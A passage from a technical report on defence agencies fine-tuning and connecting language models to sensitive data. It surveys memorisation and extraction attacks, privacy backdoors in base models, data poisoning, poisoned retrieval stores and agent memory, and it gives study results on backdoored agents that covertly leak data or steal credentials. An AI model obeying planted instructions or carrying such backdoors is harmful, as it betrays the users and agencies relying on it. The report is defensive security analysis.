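Reese also described two functions that go beyond looking up passages. Victor is supposed to detect when a significant share of the force isn't following doctrine, which means counting across thousands of observations. Soldiers will also build profiles on their phones, and when a soldier transfers to another theatre, the profile will update so that the soldier gets tactics suited to the new terrain. The profile is a form of memory in this report's terms, and it would help an intruder work out where a soldier is serving even if every document in the retrieval store were harmless.

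Bringing so many databases together also creates an access control problem that filtering documents one at a time won't solve. A unit's maintenance records and training schedule may each be unclassified, but an answer that combines them could reveal when the unit will be ready to deploy.

### Fine-tuning on military knowledge

EdgeRunner AI put military knowledge into the weights of *EdgeRunner 20B* by fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records. To make the records, the company collected military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote several question-and-answer pairs about each part of it, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair.

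The developers then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, using three settings for how much the models reason before answering. In the table, a win means that the fine-tuned model made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting.

| Test set | Questions | Origin | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Tie | Tie | Win |
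| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Written by a former Army cyber expert | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Loss | Win | Win |

The developers describe these results, apart from the two losses, as parity with GPT-5. Seven of the twelve comparisons are ties, but a tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. At medium effort, the fine-tuned model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations and 32% more on combat medicine, though the tests were too small to rule out chance. The clearest result comes from the largest test set, where the fine-tuned model did modestly better at medium and high effort.

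EdgeRunner AI also ran the tests itself. It withholds the absolute scores and the questions, citing national security for the questions. US service members and civil servants can ask to audit the data. Another language model graded the answers. The system that generated the training data also generated three of the test sets, using different prompts. The developers removed questions that closely matched training records, but the fine-tuned model may still have had an advantage because it was trained on questions in the same style.

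An agency choosing a route would find it more useful to compare the fine-tuned model with the original gpt-oss-20b using the same manuals in a retrieval store. The published results compare models, so they don't include this comparison. EdgeRunner AI's product uses both fine-tuning and retrieval, and shows links to the retrieved passages alongside the answer.

The number of passes through the training data also affects how much of the source text a model might reproduce. The developers recommend five to ten passes and used ten for the final model. Because each document produced several questions and answers, the model may have been trained on a single fact dozens of times. Their results suggest that this repetition wasn't always necessary. Two runs differed only in the number of passes, one and eight, and at medium effort their scores on all four tests were within the margin of error. An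 agency with sensitive data could start with one pass and add more only if its tests show a clear benefit.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents and answer questions about them, but did not learn from the documents. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that training would embed material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models.

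A defence official said training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would rarely see it, and only with a security clearance. Before using anything classified, the Pentagon would test how well models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

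These measures protect the data during training, but they don't determine who may query the model afterwards. Aalok Mehta, a former head of AI policy at Google and OpenAI, raised this risk. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, he warned that the information would probably not reach the public, but that if the whole department shared one model, people without the right clearance could get secrets from it. So could people who have the clearance but no approval for the relevant compartment.

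Documents published since then show interest in customised models but don't confirm whether the plan has gone ahead. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed in July 2025. The contracts allow the companies to receive sensitive information, including datasets for testing models on defence tasks, and mention "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis.

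The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, which lists the refinement of OpenAI "mission models" for "national security problem sets". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft that they didn't sign in that form. The agreement of 27 February 2026 on classified networks has the same heading, but the government redacted the text below it. All these contracts predate the March report, and "refinement" could mean training a model to refuse fewer requests rather than training it on secrets.

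In September, Vincent described models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned" but didn't explain how they were tuned. GenAI.mil is an unclassified service, so this doesn't show that training on classified data has begun.

### Why models memorise repeated and unusual records

During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. General patterns of language are enough to predict most sentences fairly well, so the model doesn't need to memorise them. But nothing else in the data helps to predict a random access code, so the model can reduce its error on the code only by memorising it. Unusual records are therefore especially likely to be memorised, and in an intelligence agency they may include source names, frequencies and coordinates.

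Repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce its training data, because each repeat adjusts the weights in the same direction. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates is therefore one of the easiest protections to apply. But exact matching won't find a fact that analysts have restated in their own words, and intelligence reports often quote and summarise one another.

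*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found that larger models memorised more, and that a model was more likely to continue a training text correctly when prompted with more of it. Someone who has the first page of a report is therefore better placed to recover the second page from the model than someone who knows only the report's subject.

### Extraction, membership and exposure

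An extraction attack gets a model to output text from its training data that the attacker did not have. A membership test takes a text the attacker has and estimates whether it was in the training data. The result could confirm that a leaked report is genuine, or that an agency has a file on a particular person.

Membership tests and extraction tests can give different results. A model may assign a noticeably higher probability to a training document than to similar documents outside its training data, which is enough for a membership test, without being able to reproduce a single sentence of it. Even if an agency's extraction tests find nothing, an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular document was used in training.

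Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure memorisation in *The Secret Sharer*. Testers plant an invented secret in the training data and train the model. They then use the model to calculate the probability of every possible version of the secret and rank these from most to least probable. The exposure of the true secret, measured in bits, is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

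Suppose the fictional agency plants the sentence "The code for depot nine is 402917". There are 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes. If the model ranks the planted code first, the code's exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it would be about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 exactly 1 bit. A model that had never seen the code would place it at a random rank, so the exposure would average about 1.4 bits.

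A six-digit code can score at most 19.9 bits, so the measure doesn't show whether 402917 came first by a narrow or a wide margin. The code also may not appear in ordinary use, because testers supply the beginning of the sentence. But an adversary who guessed that beginning could do the same. Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card and social security numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

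An agency can plant one invented code once, another five times and a third ten times, then measure how quickly exposure rises with repetition. Testing many codes at each number of repetitions would give a more reliable answer than testing one, because a single code might rank high by luck or have an unusually memorable pattern.

### What fine-tuned models have given away

Results for base models can make fine-tuning look safer than it is. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that tests for whether a text was in a large model's original training data were barely better than guessing in most cases. It attributes this partly to the training data being enormous and the model making few passes through it. Fine-tuning usually involves a much smaller dataset and more passes.

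A membership test tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Its score is the chance that it rates a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. Fu, Wang and colleagues raised the score on fine-tuned models from about 0.7 with earlier methods to about 0.9 in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2024). *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested models with LoRA adapters and reported 0.775 under cautious training settings, so using an adapter doesn't stop these tests from working.

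Extraction depends heavily on how often sensitive items are repeated in the training data. In *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), Ramakrishnan and Balaji fine-tuned small models, including versions of GPT-2, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, on data that repeated sensitive items. The share of test items that leaked rose from 0–5% to 60–75%. A combination of measures, including removing records with similar meanings and filtering outputs, reduced leakage to zero in their tests and kept about 95% of the models' usefulness. Because the repetition was deliberate, the high figures reflect careless data preparation rather than a typical fine-tuned model. The zero-leakage result may not carry over to defence data, because filters work best on patterns their designers anticipated, such as phone numbers, and troop movements have no fixed format.

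Adapters may reduce memorisation, but they don't eliminate it. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. LoRA adapters cut memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with training all the weights, with little loss of performance. If full fine-tuning leaked 50 of an agency's records, even a tenfold reduction would leave about 5, which may still be too many if one names a source.

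### Base models prepared to leak later training data

These figures apply only if the base model's publisher was honest. A malicious publisher can alter a model before release so that it leaks much more of the data customers later use to fine-tune it. Customers may not notice, because the model still does its ordinary work well.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one version in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. Before releasing a model, they trained it to respond to a hidden instruction by repeating questions from its training data. The instruction still worked after somebody else fine-tuned the model, and it made the model repeat questions from the new data as well. To extract them, the publisher needed only to send requests to the fine-tuned model and read its replies.

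The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two datasets. In a setting they consider practical, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word. Under conditions more favourable to the attacker, it recovered 94.9%. These figures cover only the questions, not the answers, but an attacker can then put the recovered questions to the model. The questions alone can also be sensitive, since they reveal which subjects an agency cares about.

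The researchers also tested a defence meant to detect models with this hidden behaviour, but an improved attack could evade it. Testing with planted codes may also fail to reveal the behaviour, because the tester doesn't know the backdoor's trigger. Training the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, is a sensible precaution because it makes the model less likely to store the questions. This should weaken the published attack, but a different one might target the answers.

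Feng and Tramèr (2024) took another approach in *Privacy Backdoors*, altering a model's weights directly so that small parts of the network act as single-use traps. When a training example activates a trap, the ordinary training update writes that example into the trap's weights. The trap then closes so that later training doesn't overwrite the example, and someone who obtains the finished weights can read it back. Feng and Tramèr built these traps for several kinds of model, including transformers that process images or text. They describe recovery of a captured example as guaranteed, whereas the usual statistical attack works only some of the time. Each trap holds only one example, so the number of traps limits how many examples an attacker can recover this way.

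The threat from either method depends on the attacker's access to the agency's model. A publisher who can't reach an isolated network can't query the model or copy its weights. An insider could do both, and an adversary could obtain a model that soldiers carry on laptops. Publishing the fine-tuned weights, as EdgeRunner AI and the Army describe doing in some form with EdgeRunner-Camo, would give the base model's publisher everything Feng and Tramèr's attack requires. Before sharing weights with an ally or a contractor, an agency should therefore treat them as if they contained the training documents.

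### Differential privacy and facts that appear in many records

Deduplication and filtering reduce known kinds of leaks. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model, even with attacks not yet invented. It does this by making training give almost the same range of results whether or not the record is in the data.

Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. A training method has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

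P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The δ term allows for cases in which the ε limit fails, and developers normally make it tiny. To provide this protection, the training software caps how much any one record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain report was in the training data. Ignoring δ, with ε = 2 nothing she learns from the model can multiply her odds by more than e², or about 7.4, so she can be at most about 7% sure. With ε = 6.7, the factor is about 812 and she could be up to 89% sure.

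Noise makes models less accurate, and how much depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reported that RoBERTa-Large, an older model, scored 87.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. The loss was small, but the guarantee was relatively weak (ε = 6.7), and choosing between a few labels is much easier than writing an intelligence summary. For *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained a billion-parameter language model from scratch with a stronger guarantee (ε at most 2). Google found no detectable memorisation, but estimated that the model was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

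Many developers accept a weak guarantee because real attacks have usually extracted far less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this reasoning fails if the base model is malicious. Starting from a model they had prepared, they came close to that limit. An agency that doesn't fully trust the publisher of its base model should therefore judge ε by the worst case. In the example above, the worst case is 89% certainty, which leaves hardly any protection.

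A more basic difficulty for defence data is that the guarantee protects individual records, while a secret may appear in many. If the depot closure appears in ten reports, the guarantee limits the effect of any one report, but the other nine still contain the closure. For all ten together, the outsider's odds could rise by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, instead of e², which is too high a limit to offer any useful protection. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Google warns that the model can generally provide information that appears in many of them. This is intended, because a model has to learn widely repeated facts to be useful. But an intelligence agency's most important secrets may also be widely repeated, since an operation produces plans, orders, supply requests and daily summaries that all mention the same place and date.

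Personal details can leak in a similar way. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) used differential privacy to protect individual sentences when they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, emails and health data. About 3% of the personal details still leaked. An agency could define a record more broadly, for example as everything about one operation, but staff would then have to find all the related documents. A larger unit also needs more noise for the same ε, so the model might learn very little.

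### Assigning the agency's data

For the fictional agency, the depot report belongs in the retrieval store because its facts are exact, they expire in March and only some users may read them. The agency's abbreviations, report formats and unclassified manuals are better suited to fine-tuning, because they change slowly and all 500 users may see them. Memory can hold a user's preferences and the state of unfinished tasks, with an expiry date on each note. A note that an agent writes while reading compartment C documents should carry the C label.

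If tests show that the agency needs to fine-tune on restricted documents, it should first remove duplicates, then train with as few passes as possible and measure exposure using codes planted in the training data. Only people approved to see all the training data should be able to query the resulting model.

The agency also has to keep the routes separate after the first decision. An analyst's question about the depot and the model's answer will probably end up in a log. If engineers later fine-tune the model on those logs, news of the closure passes from the retrieval store into the weights, although nobody decided to put it there. The developers of EdgeRunner-Camo used data from the Army's assistant CamoGPT, so this kind of reuse already happens. A log of answers drawn from compartment C needs the same restrictions on training as the C documents.

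## Keeping poisoned material out of the organisation's data

Data poisoning means placing false or malicious items in the data a model learns from or retrieves, to change its behaviour. Most organisations try to keep hostile documents out, but an intelligence agency deliberately collects text its adversaries wrote. If an adversary writes a false report that the naval fuel depot will stay open in March, and the fictional agency collects it, that report can reach the model by the same routes as the true one.

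### Who can alter each kind of data

Anyone who can publish online can influence open sources. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content, so an agency may download something different from what the compilers saw. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% (40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

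Adversaries write the material that an agency intercepts or captures, and sometimes they want the agency to find it. In 1943, British intelligence set a corpse adrift off Spain with false letters about a planned invasion, and the German high command believed them. A modern forgery might not have to convince an analyst, because software can index thousands of captured files before anyone reads them.

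Field reports come from soldiers and informants, but an informant may work for both sides, and someone with a stolen account can file reports in its owner's name. The same risk applies to posts in the U.S. Army's Victor system, which draws on soldiers' experience as well as doctrine.

Contractors often write the example answers used for fine-tuning, or grade a model's answers. Their employees, or anyone who breaks into their systems, can alter this work.

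An agent's logs contain text from the documents, web pages and tools the agent used, so anyone who wrote any of that text has written part of them, even though the logs look like internal data.

An attacker can aim at four parts of the agency's system:

| Target | What the attacker must reach | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning records | Any source that feeds the training set | The model's weights, for all its users | Usually until the agency retrains without the records |
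| Recorded agent actions used for training | A page, document or tool that the recorded agent uses | The weights, including which tools the model calls | As for fine-tuning records |
| Retrieval store | Any collection that the agency indexes | Answers to questions that bring up the planted text | Until staff remove the text and everything derived from it |
| Long-term memory | Text that an agent reads while it can save notes, or a memory that users share | Behaviour in later sessions | Until the note expires or someone deletes it |

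### The 250-document study

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have published evidence that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters more than their percentage. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

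Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's output is, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

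Adding clean documents probably does little to weaken the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a defence agency would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. The attack reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. On 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

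These results have limits. Writing gibberish or German is easy to learn, and the models trained from scratch were much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't show that the backdoors survive the realistic training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a simplified test, 100 or more corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, and a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

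Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, because someone who can guarantee a place for one web page can make that page longer. An agency should therefore put more effort into controlling its sources than into diluting bad data with good.

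### How many examples a harmful action takes

Teaching a model to take a harmful action seems to take more poisoned text than teaching it to write gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the attacker's command.

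A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, produced the command on 20% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of characters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the 250-document study, the backdoor barely worked, and the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Both figures come from single training runs. A more ordinary-looking trigger, a folder path containing a company's name, was much more effective, with a 93% success rate after training on about 500,000 poisoned documents.

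Poisoning a model through fine-tuning requires far fewer examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) paired harmful requests and a trigger with the single word "Sure", so the planted answers contained nothing harmful for a filter to catch. With 50 or more of these examples, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters became much more likely to comply when the trigger was present. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send users' information to an outside server, in one experiment while using a shop's tools and in another while browsing the web. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steal login credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agent never mentioned the theft in its replies to the user.

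| Behaviour planted by fine-tuning | Poisoned examples needed | Other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 | Training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 in total |
| Switching from English to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | Training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 in total |
| Leaking data while using shop tools | 40 had no effect and 100 gave 97% success | About 4,000 examples |
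| Leaking data while browsing | 225 for any effect and 454 for 99% success | About 45,000 examples |
| Stealing credentials after a set date | None worked below 750, and most worked from about 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples |

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, even when there was so little clean data that 750 made up almost half the total. This supports the view that the count matters more than the share, but the table shows that the count needed depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings. Chance also matters near the threshold. Four runs on the same data, with nearly identical training error, had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

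Using a LoRA adapter or a larger model doesn't remove the risk of poisoning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that backdooring an adapter took fewer poisoned examples on a model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 1.5 billion.

If the fictional agency trains an adapter on 12,000 documents, the counts in the table range from 0.4% to 8% of the training set. An attacker would struggle to slip in 1,000 documents, but one contractor could realistically slip in 50. The attacker may need even fewer if the agency generates its training examples automatically. EdgeRunner AI made several question-and-answer pairs from each part of a document. A pipeline that produces 20 pairs per document would turn 50 documents into 1,000 examples, although the language model that writes the pairs might drop the trigger.

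A contributor can also use poisoned examples to extract data that others supplied. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples made models reproduce around 6% to 7.5% of the private training data almost word for word. The rate barely changed as the training set grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000. A contractor who supplies a small part of an agency's data and can later query the model might therefore recover documents from other suppliers.

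The share of bad data does matter for some other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how a language model's general performance on clean text falls as the poisoned share rises. Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that lowering the share improved honesty slightly. Adding clean data may therefore help against carelessly written records, even though it does little against a backdoor.

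### Recorded agent actions

Developers often run a strong model as an agent, record how it completes tasks, and use the recordings to train a cheaper model. An attacker who can't alter the training set directly can instead plant instructions in a web page or tool that the strong agent will use. If the agent follows them, the recording of it doing so becomes training data for the cheaper model. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

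Researchers planted an instruction to leak data in the output of a shop's logging tool, which put 200 poisoned examples into a training set of 4,000. The cheaper model obeyed this prompt injection in 17% of tests before training and in all of them afterwards. In the web-browsing experiment, the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

The developer might also think the training had gone well, because the shop agent's success rate on legitimate tasks rose from 23% to 44%. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks, raised the success rate of a directly poisoned model by about 10 percentage points and left the backdoor intact. The leak didn't stop the agent from finishing its task, so leaking didn't reduce its reward.

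Studies have reached different results on whether later clean training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate of a backdoor they had inserted through fine-tuning close to zero. But Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on as many as 5,000 clean examples, and the models still leaked information in more than 90% of tests on airline customer-service tasks. Their models had first been trained on much more heavily poisoned data, which may explain part of the difference. An agency with only a few thousand clean recordings can't count on them to remove a backdoor.

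The fictional agency would face this problem if it recorded agents summarising captured documents and then trained a model on the recordings. An instruction hidden in one captured file could teach the model to obey similar text in later files.

### The retrieval store

An attacker can poison a retrieval store without training the model. The planted text must resemble a likely question closely enough for the search to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer. The 2024 study *PoisonedRAG* met both conditions with five planted texts for each question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the attack's success rate above 90%.

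A large store offers little protection because the search selects the most relevant passages. If the agency's runtime fetches ten passages about the depot, five planted ones could make up half the results, whether the store holds 2,000 documents or 200,000. The attacker has to guess what analysts will ask, but a fuel depot's closing date is an obvious subject.

*AgentPoison*, another 2024 study, combined planted records with a trigger in the user's request. It reported an average success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Answers to other requests hardly changed, so routine accuracy tests would probably miss the attack.

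A poisoned data store is easier to repair than poisoned model weights, but removing the planted text may not be enough. Suppose the text makes a false claim about a depot, and an analyst asks the agent about that depot and files its answer as a new report. The claim is now in the store twice, the second time under a trusted colleague's name. If staff record only who wrote the new report, and not where its claims came from, they won't find the second copy when they remove the original.

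The software can reduce the influence of a few bad passages by having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. *RobustRAG* (2024) showed that this can guarantee a correct answer to some questions if only a few of the passages are corrupt. The guarantee does not hold if most of them are planted. The method also works better for short factual answers than for summaries that combine details from several reports.

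### Long-term memory

When an agent can save notes to its memory, an attacker can poison that memory through anything the agent reads. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT store a false memory. The stored instructions then made the Mac app send later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI fixed that leak, but the attack showed that a single prompt injection can affect sessions where the user never opens the malicious page.

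When users share a memory, an attacker may need only an ordinary account to poison it. In an attack called MINJA, Dong and colleagues (2025) had no direct access to the stored memory, but their questions caused an agent to save harmful reasoning steps, which it later applied to other users' requests. Keeping each user's memory separate prevents this attack but also prevents colleagues from benefiting from each other's work.

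An agent's memory can also become unsafe without an attacker. The Shanghai study by Liu and colleagues reports that agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they accumulated experience, and that written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. It is therefore better for the runtime to control what agents save than to instruct them to save notes carefully. For example, the runtime can record each note's source and require a person to approve notes that an agent writes while reading outside material.

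### How many documents reviewers would have to read

Suppose 250 of the agency's 200,000 documents are poisoned, or one in 800. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − 1/800)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 2,400 documents. At five minutes each, reading them would take 200 hours.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only one in ten, they must read about 24,000 documents for the same chance of finding one. That would take one person 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of work. Reviewers could plausibly miss this many because poisoned text can look routine. For example, Hu and colleagues used a document written as a note about a minor software repair.

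Finding one poisoned document leaves the others in place. If reviewers who recognise one in ten poisoned documents read the entire collection, they would remove about 25 and leave about 225, which is more than enough for the first three backdoors in the fine-tuning table. Sampling can therefore help detect that a collection has a problem, but it is not a way to clean it.

Knowing where documents came from makes the search much easier, but only if the agency has a reason to suspect a particular supplier. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a contractor who supplied 5,000, one in 20 of that contractor's documents would be poisoned. Reviewers who recognise one in ten poisoned documents would need to read about 600 of the contractor's documents. If the agency had no particular suspect and checked 40 suppliers of that size equally, reviewers would again have to read 24,000 documents.

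### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The main government guidance is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It identifies three areas of risk: the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift, in which the data a system meets gradually stops resembling its training data. The guidance recommends practices but doesn't measure how much poisoned data each one stops. The framework for AI contractors that the US Congress ordered in section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act must also cover data poisoning.

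The guidance advises organisations to record where data came from and how it changed, in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. For the agency, each entry should name the document's original author, how the document arrived and everything that staff or software made from it. A summary should be treated as coming from its least trusted source, so that an adversary's claim doesn't become more credible when an agent rewrites it. If staff later discover that a report is false, they can use the log to find the notes, answers and training examples made from it. However, an accurate record doesn't make the content safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the same point about signatures, hashes and lineage records, which improve transparency but don't establish how a model will behave.

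A signature on a finished dataset lets the training software reject any file changed after approval. The guidance recommends signing the original data and each later revision, using methods designed to withstand quantum computers. For datasets collected from the web, comparing each download's hash with the one recorded when the dataset was compiled shows whether the content has changed. As with signed software, neither check detects poison present before approval.

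Requiring two people to approve each change stops an insider, or a thief with one stolen account, from changing the data alone. It works less well if the second person has to approve 5,000 records at once and doesn't read them. The agency could ask the second person to approve the source and to examine a random sample instead. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested two-person approval, so the case for it is based on how it works in other security procedures.

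Quarantine means keeping a separate collection for material that an adversary may have written. Analysts still need to search this collection, so the platform should label any passage from it that appears in an answer and present the contents as claims. The agency should exclude the collection from fine-tuning and prevent agents from saving unreviewed notes while they read it. The same restrictions should apply to those agents' logs, because environment poisoning enters the training data through recordings of agents' activity. Quarantine depends on staff knowing which material is hostile, and they may not suspect a field report from a compromised informant.

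Automated checks can find duplicates and unusual items. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining influence by submitting the same text many times, but a language model can easily rewrite the text in hundreds of styles. Hu and colleagues deliberately varied the topic and form of their poisoned documents. Searching for strange strings also misses many attacks, and it is most likely to catch the triggers that work least well. In the web-browsing tests by Boisvert and colleagues, a trigger made of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time when 5% of the data was poisoned, while a random-looking trigger of the same length worked 8% of the time.

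Boisvert and colleagues also ran four screening models over their training data. None found more than 8% of the directly poisoned records. One flagged 52% of the clean shop records, because normal customer data contains addresses and card numbers. Intelligence reports contain names, coordinates and codes, so they might cause similar false alarms. AprielGuard had the best result, finding 69% of the recordings from poisoned web pages without flagging any clean ones. It still missed more than 370 poisoned recordings, and 225 had been enough to have some effect.

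An agency that suspects one data source can train a comparison model without it. Pallakonda and colleagues did this, keeping the training method the same but removing the poisoned half of the data. The two models were almost equally accurate on ordinary requests, at 88.0% with the poisoned data and 87.7% without it. When the trigger date was present, the poisoned model tried to steal credentials in 99.6% of cases and the comparison model never did. This is strong evidence that the poisoned data caused the behaviour.

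The researchers knew the trigger, however, and an agency wouldn't. Comparing the models on ordinary questions would have revealed almost nothing. It would be better to build test questions from the suspect source's own documents, which are the most likely place to find the trigger. The agency should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, because a source with a borderline number of poisoned examples may produce a backdoor in one run but not another. This is practical for small adapters, but training a comparison model for each of 40 suppliers with three seeds would take 120 runs.

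### How secrecy helps and hinders

Secrecy limits who can put a document directly into the agency's systems, so strangers can't edit a report in compartment C the way they can edit an online encyclopaedia. Secrecy provides much less protection for material the agency collects from outside, because the adversary can write it without access to the agency's network.

Secrecy also limits who can find a poisoned document. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned items first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This advantage depends on having enough people to inspect them. Only 20 of the agency's 500 users may read all three compartments. Splitting the sample of 24,000 documents among them would give each person 100 hours of reading. The agency also can't publish the collection and invite outsiders to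 look for errors, or send a suspicious file to a commercial screening service.

Dividing the review among the compartments would spread the work but could hide a pattern across them. If an attacker planted similar reports in A, B and C, each team might see a few odd documents without realising that others had found the same thing. The teams can run automated checks within their own compartments and share hashes of documents confirmed as poisoned, but a hash finds only exact copies. A description detailed enough to help another team find reworded versions may reveal what the original compartment is about.

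## Controlling who can draw on which information

Compartments restrict who may use the finished system as well as who may check its data. Of the fictional agency's 500 users, 420 have approval for one compartment, 60 for two and 20 for all three. An analyst approved only for A should receive nothing from B or C, whether she asks for it openly, tricks the model or is given it by mistake. The agency can enforce this with ordinary program code that controls which information the model can draw on, or it can teach the model to refuse. In published tests, models taught to refuse still had gaps that an attacker could find within a few questions.

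### The Bell–LaPadula rules

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation worked out a mathematical model of how a computer should handle classified files. Every file and every running program has a label, which consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's compartments. Secret {A, B} therefore dominates Secret {A}, but neither Secret {A} nor Secret {B} dominates the other. The model has two main rules:

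- A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label (no reading up).
- A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label (no writing down).

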